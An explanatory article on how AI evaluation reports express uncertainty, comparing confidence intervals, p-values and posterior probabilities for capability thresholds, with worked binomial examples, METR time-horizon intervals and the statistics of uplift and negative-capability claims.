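# Posterior Probabilities, Confidence Intervals and P-values in AI Evaluation Reports

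## The proposal and the terms it depends on

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks or prompts for an AI system, with a rule for scoring the results. Developers, government institutes and outside testers run evaluations before a new model's release. They publish the results in a document called a model report, model card or system card, which usually covers many evaluations.

Some of these tests measure ordinary usefulness. Others measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Scores on these tests matter more because a developer or regulator may have set a capability or safety threshold, which is a level of ability or harm that requires a response, such as stronger security, a restricted release, or no release. Someone then has to judge from the test results whether the model has reached that level.

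Executives who decide on a release, boards that answer for the decision, and regulators often make this judgement without having run the tests themselves. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that governments and other outsiders need the evidence in model reports to avoid both too much caution and too little, and that the need is greatest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it often cannot reverse such a release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), adds people who issue credentials, check regulatory compliance or underwrite insurance, and asks NIST to remember that many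 of them have no technical training.

These readers cannot answer their question from a score alone, because another batch of tasks would have given a somewhat different score. Developers who acknowledge this may add a confidence interval or a p-value. One proposed reform is for developers to report a posterior probability instead, which is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given the test results and prior knowledge.

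### One test and three ways to report it

Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 dangerous-capability tasks drawn independently from one large pool. The model gets one attempt at each task, and a grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The model solves 4. Before the test, the developer had committed to treating the model as dangerous if it could solve more than 20% of such tasks.

The observed score is 8%, but the developer's undertaking concerns the success rate, θ, which is the unknown long-run proportion of tasks of this kind that the model would complete. The threshold, t, is 20%. The score can differ from the success rate because of sampling uncertainty, the luck of which 50 tasks came up and how the model happened to respond. A model whose θ was exactly 8% would average four successes in 50 tasks, but in about one batch out of five it would have fewer than two successes or more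 than six.

The same arithmetic also gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown θ. If θ were 8%, the probability of getting exactly 4 in 50 would be about 20%. If θ were 20%, it would be about 1.3%. A rate of 8% therefore accounts for the data much better than a rate of 20% does. But the likelihood doesn't tell us how probable either rate is, because a rate can fit the data well and still be hard to believe on other grounds.

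The prior represents those other grounds as a probability distribution for θ before the new data are used. It might come from an earlier model's results, expert opinion, or a decision to favour no rate over any other. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood at every value of θ, then rescaled so that the total is one. The threshold probability is the share of the posterior that lies above t.

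Here are three sentences that a developer could truthfully write about the 4 successes in 50.

- The model solved 8% of the tasks (95% confidence interval: 2.2% to 19.2%).
- The model's success rate is significantly below the 20% threshold (one-sided p = 0.018).
- Starting from a prior that treats all success rates as equally plausible, the probability that the model's success rate exceeds 20% is 1.6%.

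All three sentences are reassuring, but they mean different things, which a busy reader could miss. The 95% in the confidence interval describes the procedure that produced it, which would give a range containing the true θ in at least 95% of repetitions of the study. The p-value is the probability of a result of 4 or lower if θ is 20%. Only the last sentence gives a probability that the model is over the threshold.

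The p-value (1.8%) and the threshold probability (1.6%) are close largely by coincidence. Someone who expected a success rate of around 30%, and gave that expectation the weight of 20 earlier tasks, would get a threshold probability of about 9% from the same 50 results, but the p-value would still be 1.8%.

### What reports contain and what guidance asks for

Reports often give only a score, so the choice between these sentences does not arise. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a newsletter post on evaluation statistics, reports that only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks (fixed, reusable sets of test items) used any statistical test. According to the post, when developers add error bars to their charts, the bars almost always show the standard error, a measure of how much a score typically differs from the true rate.

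In the example, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, so a bar showing one standard error either side of the estimate runs from roughly 4% to 12%. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 19%. A reader who mistakes the standard error bar for the 95% interval will think the threshold is comfortably far off, when the 95% interval stops just short of it.

Guidance has begun to discourage reporting scores alone. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure, makes eight recommendations, including using statistical methods to compare models. NIST released its own draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. The draft is voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff, on benchmarks that software runs and scores automatically. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication on US government business, NIST recommends that evaluators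 report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. Comments closed on March 31, and no final version had appeared by early December. NIST has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of test. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it invited comments until February 22 on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much access to a model improves what people can do.

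Guidance on how to run a test is easier to find than guidance on what to conclude from one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is made up of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 and advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's best performance and debugging the test code. The network places the interpretation of results outside the document's scope, although an executive with a threshold to apply is looking for that interpretation.

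STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, goes further in that direction. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, refined with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A reviewer can mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test of a dangerous model could satisfy all of them.

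Two of the criteria bear on the proposal. Under one, evaluators should report a measure of statistical uncertainty with every score, such as a confidence interval or standard error, and the number of times they ran the test. Under the other, they should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern and whether they fixed those scores beforehand. The paper's sample text treats a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test as strong evidence against expert-level ability, because human novices score 60%. No criterion calls for a posterior probability.

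The standard asks for a confidence interval, but the reasons McCaslin and colleagues give sound like reasons for a posterior probability. They write that uncertainty measures indicate how confident to be that the reported figures represent the model's true performance, and that a score past a rule-out mark should imply high confidence that the capability is absent at a concerning level. Taken at face value, both remarks describe a degree of belief about the model. This is limited evidence, since people who know the difference between a confidence interval and a posterior also talk this way. But it does suggest that even people who ask for confidence intervals already want something like a posterior.

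Practice in 2025 fell well short of either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared STREAM with the reports on three models released that spring: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria the paper counted, 16 were met wholly or partly by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included stating what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion. All three reports covered a version of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but it omitted the human expert scores that the other two developers supplied.

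The three reports came out before STREAM, so they could not have followed it. The sample is also small and more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. Still, the comparison shows that even developers with comparatively thorough reports left out basic information about uncertainty. Some of the dissatisfaction with confidence intervals may come from reports not including them.

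### The argument for threshold probabilities

The case for the proposal has five premises.

1. Decision-makers need to know how probable it is that the model has crossed the threshold.
2. Confidence intervals and p-values do not give them that probability.
3. Evaluators can find a prior that they can defend.
4. Readers understand a posterior probability better than they understand a confidence interval or a p-value.
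5. The threshold is definite enough for the crossing of it to have a probability.

If all five premises are true, reports should state threshold probabilities. The premises are very different in kind, and a reader may find one obvious and another indefensible.

The appeal to what decision-makers need is easiest to understand in a less clear case than the running example. Suppose the model had solved 9 tasks out of 50. Its score of 18% is still under 20%, so a rule based only on the score would allow its release. But if all success rates were considered equally plausible initially, the probability that θ exceeds 20% is now 42%. Executives who would release a model at 1.6% might well refuse at 42%, and their choice should depend on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model compared with holding back a safe one. They can use the probability directly in that comparison. Defenders of confidence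 intervals can fairly reply that the 95% interval for 9 in 50, about 9% to 31%, also warns of the problem because it clearly includes the threshold. However, the interval doesn't give the probability that θ is above 20%.

Confidence intervals and p-values are, by definition, not probabilities about θ, and few statisticians of any school would dispute this. It is less settled whether the difference matters in practice when the numbers are as close as 1.8% and 1.6%.

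Many readers will object to the need for a prior. The prior in the third sentence of the example treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which implies that the model had an 80% chance of being over the threshold before it was tested. That may be suitably cautious, or it may be absurd for a small model whose predecessor could solve none of the tasks. The developer would be the natural party to choose the prior because it usually knows most about the model, but it also has the most to gain from a low number.

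Whether readers understand posterior probabilities better is an empirical question, and introspection is a poor guide to it. "There is a 1.6% probability that the model is over the threshold" is easier to repeat in a board meeting than the definition of a confidence interval. But it may also be easy to misunderstand, since a board member could remember the 1.6% and forget the prior it depends on.

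The remaining premise, that the threshold is definite, has less to do with statistics. In the example, the threshold is a number and the pool of tasks is given, so it is clear what the probability refers to. Real cases are seldom this clear. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observes that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone show that the measurement is valid, meaning that it reflects the ability it is taken to measure.

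The virology test shows how much this can matter. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that when the makers later ran both models on that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Each version has its own θ, so even a correctly computed posterior for the first would give no information about o3's improvement over o1 on the second.

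Elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, raises the same difficulty. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which techniques such as training a model to use tools raised scores enough to rival those of much larger models. The 1.6% in the example is therefore a probability about the model as the developer prompted and equipped it, and θ might be different for a more determined user. This matters most for claims that a system lacks a dangerous capability, because weak elicitation tends to support them. The confidence interval and the p-value have this weakness to the same degree, so it is no reason to prefer them.

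The proposal has two main rivals. One is better frequentist reporting, which treats probability as long-run frequency. Its supporters would fix bad intervals by using enough tasks, setting thresholds in advance and stating error rates openly. They also question whether decision-makers need a probability about the particular model being tested. A regulator might prefer a rule with a known limit on its error rate. If a model's true success rate is 20% or higher, a rule that clears only models that solve 5 or fewer of 50 tasks will wrongly clear it less than 5% of the time, whatever anybody believed before the test.

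The other rival uses the likelihood without a prior. Its supporters would have the developer report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Four successes in 50 are about 16 times as probable if θ is 8% as they are if θ is 20%. An executive who initially thought the model dangerous and a colleague who doubted it could both accept that figure and still disagree about the release.

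## What a confidence interval guarantees

Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937. He required that intervals from a 95% procedure contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, whatever that value is. Statisticians now usually require only "at least 95%". According to *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015), Neyman wanted researchers to collect the data, compute the two limits, and state that the true value lies between them. Researchers who always did this would make true statements 95% of the time.

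A procedure's coverage is the share of repetitions in which its interval contains θ. The true value θ is fixed, and only the limits change between repetitions. Before the developer in the running example draws the 50 tasks, the interval has a 95% chance of containing θ. Once the model has solved 4 of them, the interval is 2.2% to 19.2%, nothing random is left, and θ is either inside it or not. Neyman considered whether one could then give a 95% probability to θ being inside, and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative". He added in 1941 that the user of an interval merely decides to behave as if it contained the true value, and that this involves no belief about the value.

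The 95% is an average over all the data that might have turned up, so it isn't necessarily the chance that a particular interval contains the true value. The observed data may show that this interval is much more or less likely than average to contain it. Many people find this evasive, because they think that if 95% of such intervals contain the true value, they should be 95% sure of this one. The statistician Arthur Bowley made much the same complaint in 1934, when he wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". He wanted the chance that the true value lay within the limits, and saw that getting it would take a judgement about which values were likely beforehand, which Neyman hoped to avoid.

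### Three intervals for 4 successes in 50

Neyman's definition doesn't single out one procedure. For a simple success rate there are three in common use, and they give different answers.

The most familiar relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Write s for the observed score and n for the number of tasks. The interval is then

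s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

where the square root is the standard error. For 4 in 50 this gives 0.5% to 15.5%. The weak point is that the formula computes the standard error as if θ were equal to the score. When a model has an unlucky batch and scores too low, the formula also makes the standard error too small, so the interval is both in the wrong place and too narrow.

Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 avoids this. It takes each possible value of θ in turn and keeps it if the score lies within 1.96 of the standard errors which that θ would imply, that is, if |s − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Solving for θ, with z = 1.96, gives

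(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

or 3.2% to 18.8% in the example. The middle of this range is 11%, somewhat above the score.

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval does not use a normal approximation. In the running example, its upper limit, 19.2%, is the θ at which a result of 4 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit, 2.2%, is the θ at which a result of 4 or more would have that probability. The interval's coverage never falls below 95%, but because the number of successes must be a whole number, the coverage is usually above 95% and the interval is wider than necessary.

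| Procedure | 95% interval, 4 of 50 | 95% interval, 5 of 50 | Actual coverage if θ is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.5% to 15.5% | 1.7% to 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Wilson | 3.2% to 18.8% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 94.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.2% to 19.2% | 3.3% to 21.8% | 96.8% |

The last column gives the total probability of all the results whose interval would contain 8%. The column for 5 successes shows how the choice of procedure could affect a release. Suppose a developer clears a model whenever the whole interval lies below 20%. With 5 successes, the developer would clear the model using the normal approximation but not using either of the other two procedures. If θ were exactly 20%, the developer would wrongly clear the model in 4.8% of tests with the normal approximation and in less than 2% with either of the others. A 95% interval should miss θ about 2.5% of the time at each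 end.

### When nothing goes wrong in the test

Tests of harmful behaviour often produce no failures. Suppose a developer sends a model 520 prompts that invite a harmful answer, and it never gives one. The observed failure rate and its standard error are both zero, so the normal approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval rules out any rate of harmful answers above zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that some normal-approximation intervals on a real 20-question test of tool use shrank to a single point, while others extended below 0% or above 100%.

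Clopper and Pearson's reasoning still works when a test finds no harmful responses. If the model does harm at a rate θ, the chance of seeing none on n independent prompts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.57% for 520 prompts. If the true rate were any higher, a test would find no harmful responses less than one time in twenty. The bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% allowance for error above it, because the concern is underestimating the harm rate. The two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for error above its upper limit, which is 0.71%, so a report needs to state which of the two it gives.

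When θ is small, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − θ is close to −θ and that of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%. Negative claims therefore need many prompts. A bound of one harm in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts with no harm observed, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. The prompts also have to be independent and of the kind the claim covers, so 520 rewordings of a single request would be much weaker evidence.

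### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues use a story from the statistical literature to show that an interval can have exactly the right coverage and still be a bad guide. A 10-metre submersible has lost contact with its ship, which has one chance to drop a line to the rescue hatch at the exact midpoint of the hull. The rescuers' only clues are two bubbles, each equally likely to have risen from any point along the hull.

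A statistician on board proposes to say that the hatch lies between the two bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the two will be on opposite sides half the time. This makes the proposal a valid 50% confidence procedure.

If the bubbles appear at 0.5 metres and 9.5 metres along a line, the hatch must be between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, because neither bubble can have come from more than 5 metres away from it. The "50%" interval is then certain to contain the hatch. If the bubbles appear at 1 metre and 1.5 metres, the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6 metres, and the interval covers only half a metre of that 9.5-metre range. Among all pairs of bubbles half a metre apart, only about 5% of the intervals contain the hatch. Bubbles that are closer together give a narrower interval, which looks more precise, even though they leave the rescuers less certain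 where the hatch is.

Among procedures with equal coverage, Neyman preferred the one that most often excludes false values. That criterion doesn't help here, because the best interval by that measure is a slightly trimmed version of the bubble-to-bubble interval, with the same 5% success rate when the bubbles are half a metre apart. A Bayesian who starts by treating all locations as equally plausible would take the middle half of the possible positions. That interval contains the hatch 50% of the time at every spacing of the bubbles, yet it ranks below the trimmed one on Neyman's criterion.

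Morey and colleagues found a version of this problem in a standard method for estimating how much of the variation in an experiment comes from differences between groups. In their example of three groups with ten people each, a test statistic of 0.175 gives a very narrow 68% interval, from 0 to 0.01. At 0.174 the interval disappears, although the data have hardly changed. A Bayesian interval for the same results is much wider. The interval from 0% to 0% after a run of prompts with no harmful responses is a cruder failure of the same type, since it can be right only if the model would never do harm.

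### What frequentists can say in reply

Few frequentists would defend the bubble-to-bubble interval. They require a procedure to have correct coverage at a minimum, and they can add other criteria. A common first step is to remove impossible values from the interval, but the submarine example shows that this may leave most of the problem unsolved.

A better reply is to condition on the relevant feature of the data, which here is the distance between the bubbles. The statistician R. A. Fisher held that if an interval succeeds more or less often than its nominal rate in an identifiable group of results, membership of that group matters to the inference. So the rescuers should ask how often a procedure works among bubbles that are the same distance d apart as the ones they saw. The midpoint of two such bubbles is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 − d/2 metres of the hatch, so a range extending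 2.5 − d/4 metres either side of the midpoint will contain the hatch in exactly 50% of cases. This is the Bayesian's interval, but deriving it this way doesn't require a prior.

Readers of a draft told Morey and colleagues that frequentists might well prefer the Bayesian interval. They answer that the likelihood has no special standing in Neyman's theory, where only the long-run performance of a procedure counts. That is a fair answer to a strict follower of Neyman, but less so to someone who shares Fisher's concern with relevant groups of results. The submarine example shows that coverage alone does not make an interval informative.

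Conditioning also matters in AI evaluation. Suppose half of the developer's pool consists of coding tasks and half of laboratory tasks, and the model is far better at coding. By chance, 35 of the 50 tasks drawn are laboratory tasks. An interval from the total score has the right coverage over all the batches that could have been drawn, but the developer can see that this batch was unusually hard. The developer can correct for this by estimating the two success rates separately and weighting them equally, or avoid it by drawing 25 tasks of each kind from the start.

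In the running example, which has a fixed number of independent tasks of one kind, the number of successes holds all the information the results give about θ, so there is nothing like the bubble spacing left to condition on. The confidence interval and the posterior interval then nearly coincide. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally plausible, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 3.3% to 18.9%, while the Wilson interval runs from 3.2% to 18.8%. An executive who reads the Wilson interval as having a 95% probability of containing θ has misunderstood it, as many researchers do, but would act on nearly the right numbers, provided they would accept that prior. This makes the complaint that confidence intervals answer the wrong question much less serious, at least for the simplest tests.

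### How the intervals perform in simulated evaluations

Nobody can check an interval's coverage on a real model, because nobody knows the model's θ. Bowyer and colleagues therefore simulated evaluations with known values of θ. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They ran this simulation of 80,000 evaluations five times. For every evaluation, they computed intervals by several procedures, and they counted how often each procedure's intervals contained the true success rate.

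Even at 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to imitate repeating the study, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for the score of a single model. Clopper-Pearson intervals tended to be too wide.

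They criticise Miller's recommendation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) to compute standard errors and normal-approximation intervals for language-model tests. They accept the practice when a test has thousands of questions, but the more specialised tests are often small because good questions are expensive to write. Their examples include a test of 15 problems from a mathematics competition and another of 75 machine-learning contests.

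Many tests contain clusters of related questions, such as several about the same passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones. Miller addressed this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation within each cluster.

The effect can be large. Suppose the 50 tasks in the running example were ten families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a family. The variance of the score would be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the normal approximation's upper limit would rise from 15.5% to 21%, which is above the threshold.

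When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests, the clustered standard error did not restore the right coverage in small samples. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals don't solve this problem either, because they assume independent questions. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate kept the right coverage at all sample sizes. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made frequentist method for small clustered samples.

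The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian intervals used as a prior, and they generated the clustered results from the same model that they then fitted. When the prior matches the distribution of the true values, 95% credible intervals must cover 95% of them on average. In further runs with mismatched priors, Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal approximation, but that is a rather weak standard. The headline results also average over all success rates, whereas Neyman required 95% coverage at every rate. A procedure could do well on average but badly at rates close to zero, the rates that matter for a claim that a model is harmless. The normal approximation still falls short regardless of how the simulations were set up, since its coverage in the running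 example was 91.2% by exact calculation.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes some of the most closely watched intervals in AI evaluation, which are for a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the measurements use 228 tasks in 79 families. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

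No simple formula gives an interval for that point, so METR bootstraps it. The program draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again (METR, 2026). It repeats this many times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Drawing whole families is sensible because it allows for clustering. Bowyer and colleagues' results for the ordinary bootstrap are still a reason to question the interval's coverage, although their simulations didn't include a procedure this elaborate.

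The intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper limit is eleven times the lower. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator with a threshold of 8, 24 or 60 hours would get no clear answer from this interval.

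Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to a test that is now almost too easy for the best models. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 66 hours depends on extending the curve well past the data. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

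These intervals are wide, but they cover only the uncertainty from chance in which tasks and attempts were sampled. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, and it lists several others that the resampling leaves out. One is the shape of the curve, since reasonable alternatives lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Another is programming error. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's program made the curves too shallow, and correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake, because the program repeated it in every resample.

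The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Its rough correction for this noise would shorten the longest horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found a bias in the other direction, with horizons 28% to 47% longer after accounting for people who tried a task and failed.

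METR judged in March that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly leave the estimate inside the published interval. That is reassuring about the interval's width, but it doesn't establish 95% coverage, which is about containing the true horizon rather than other estimates of it. ErnestScribbler also found that letting the human times vary at random widens the intervals by only 14%. A consistent error is far more serious. If METR's human testers were all faster or all slower than typical experts, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Adding more tasks would not reduce that error if the same people timed them.

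## P-values and tests of whether a threshold has been crossed

A p-value starts from a null hypothesis, which is a claim about θ that the evaluator tries to disprove. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that θ is 20%, exactly at the threshold. The p-value is the probability, if that were true, of data at least as far from it as the data observed. The developer wants to show that the model is below the threshold, so only low scores count against the null hypothesis. The p-value is therefore the total probability of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 successes:

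p = Σ C(50, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.0000 + 0.0002 + 0.0011 + 0.0044 + 0.0128 = 0.0185

where k runs from 0 to 4 and C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 50.

An evaluator who wants a yes-or-no answer chooses a significance level beforehand, usually 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if p is at or below that level. The Type I error rate is how often the evaluator would reject the null hypothesis when it is true. With 50 tasks, 5 successes give p = 0.048 and 6 give p = 0.103, so the evaluator would clear the model if it succeeded on 5 or fewer. This rule would wrongly clear a model with a true success rate of 20% in 4.8% of tests.

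The calculation of p = 0.018 assumes that θ is 20%, so the result does not mean that θ has a 1.8% probability of being 20%. Suppose a regulator receives reports on 1,000 models, of which 900 have a success rate of 20% and 100 have a rate of 8%. About 12 of the 900 and 20 of the 100 would solve exactly 4 of 50 tasks. All 32 reports would give p = 0.018, but more than a third of them would be about models at the threshold. If instead 100 of the models had a rate of 20% and 900 had a rate of 8%, fewer than 1% of the reports with p = 0.018 would be about models at the threshold.

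The p-value also depends on the evaluator's other assumptions. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of attempts to reform statistical practice, Patra and Jha (2026) stress that a small p-value shows a conflict between the data and the whole set of assumptions, and that the false assumption may not be the null hypothesis. If the 50 tasks were ten families of five related tasks, with the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the p-value would rise from 0.018 to roughly 0.11.

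### The burden of proof

An evaluator could just as well start from the hypothesis that the model is safe, with θ at or below 20%, and flag the model only if its score is significantly higher than 20%, which reverses the burden of proof. The table compares the two approaches at the 5% significance level.

| Number of tasks | Model at 40% passes, if the null is "safe" | Model at 40% passes, if the null is "dangerous" | Model at 8% passes, if the null is "dangerous" |
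|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 10% | under 0.01% | 79% |

If the null hypothesis is that the model is safe, a small test favors a developer whose model is dangerous. A five-task test will rarely produce a significant result, even if the model's success rate is twice the permitted rate. If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, five tasks are too few to reject it, because a model at the 20% threshold would fail all five about a third of the time. The smallest test that can bring p below 5% has 14 tasks, and the model must fail all of them.

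*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) uses the second approach to check an automated evaluator for false positives. The evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 13.9% on its false-positive rate. The protocol had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, so the evaluator passed. It would have failed with a tolerance of 10%. The paper limits its claim to components of the kind sampled and does not say that the evaluator has no false positives.

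Studies of harmful uplift, which ask how much a model helps people do something dangerous, have usually put the burden of proof the other way, on showing that uplift exists. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public results, seven of which include a finding of "not significant". Two of Anthropic's studies had 8 and 10 people per condition. With 8 people in each group, a difference must be about one and a half standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is very large for behavioural research. In another Anthropic study, people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people without it when drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, but this difference was also not significant. A reader could easily take that result as evidence of no uplift, when the study only failed to rule out the possibility that there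 was none.

### Equivalence tests

The usual frequentist remedy is an equivalence test. The evaluator decides beforehand how large an effect would matter, then tests the hypothesis that the effect is at least that large. In the standard version, called two one-sided tests, the evaluator sets a limit in each direction, tests whether the effect is at or beyond each one, and concludes that the effect is negligible only after rejecting both hypotheses. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits.

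Patra and Jha illustrate the difference with an invented trial of a reading app. A school district considers gains below 0.2 standard deviations too small to pay for. A gain of 0.30 with 100 pupils per group gives a p-value of 0.034, and so does a gain of 0.03 with 10,000 per group. In the larger trial, the 90% interval runs from 0.007 to 0.053, so the app's effect is statistically significant but too small to matter. In the smaller trial, the interval runs from 0.067 to 0.533, which includes 0.2, so the district can't tell whether the app is worth buying.

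For a capability threshold, only the upper limit matters, because a model that is less capable than expected is not a safety concern. The test of "θ is 20% or more" is therefore one of the two one-sided tests that make up an equivalence test. In the running example, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 17.4%, which is below the 20% threshold. This is equivalent to p being below 5%.

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to replace claims of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests. They argue that these studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They therefore ask for at least 95% power at the 5% significance level, whereas psychologists often accept 80% power. Power is how often a test rejects its null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true.

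Their measure is the uplift ratio U, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it, and their example of the smallest effect of safety concern is U = 5. The required sample size depends heavily on this choice. If 5% of unaided novices complete a task, detecting a fivefold improvement with 95% power takes about 80 people per group by the usual approximation, while detecting a doubling takes about 720. The highest ratio in their own list is 2.5, for Claude Opus 4, so a study planned around U = 5 could have little power to detect any of the ratios that earlier studies reported. If a tripling would also be alarming, the study should be larger.

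### How many trials a negative claim needs

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the negative claim as a one-sided test like the one in the running example. The evaluator sets a threshold, runs n independent trials, counts the successes, and asks whether the data justify concluding that the true rate is below the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests, which don't rely on the normal approximation, and power curves for them. They applied these to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The evaluators had run too few trials to support those claims, but this doesn't mean that the models were dangerous.

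In the running example, the test clears a model with a success rate of 4% about 99% of the time. This power falls to 79% for a success rate of 8%, 44% for 12% and 22% for 15%. A developer whose model is safe but close to the threshold will therefore usually fail to show that it is safe with 50 tasks, and could fairly object if a regulator treated that failure as proof of danger.

For rarer behaviour, the rule of three gives only the minimum number of trials. To show that a rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 trials with no successes. But a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would produce at least one success in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. If the developer instead runs 473 trials and allows one success, the Type I error rate stays at 5% and the power rises to 92%. For a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, 80% power requires about 1,900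 trials. When the threshold is very low, clean results are also less informative than they look. A model that did harm once in 1,000 prompts on average would have a 59% chance of completing 520 prompts without an incident. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also finds, using likelihood ratios, that a clean run of that length barely distinguishes between very low rates.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce the number of trials with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which lets the evaluator stop when the evidence is strong enough. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. In the running example, the developer would use the test to compare a rate of 20% with a rate of 8%, starting from a likelihood ratio of 1. Each failed task is 0.92/0.80 = 1.15 times as probable at 8% as at 20%, so it multiplies the ratio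 by 1.15. Each solved task multiplies it by 0.08/0.20 = 0.4. For a Type I error rate of about 5% and power of about 80%, Wald's rule is to clear the model when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16 and to stop without clearing it when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21.

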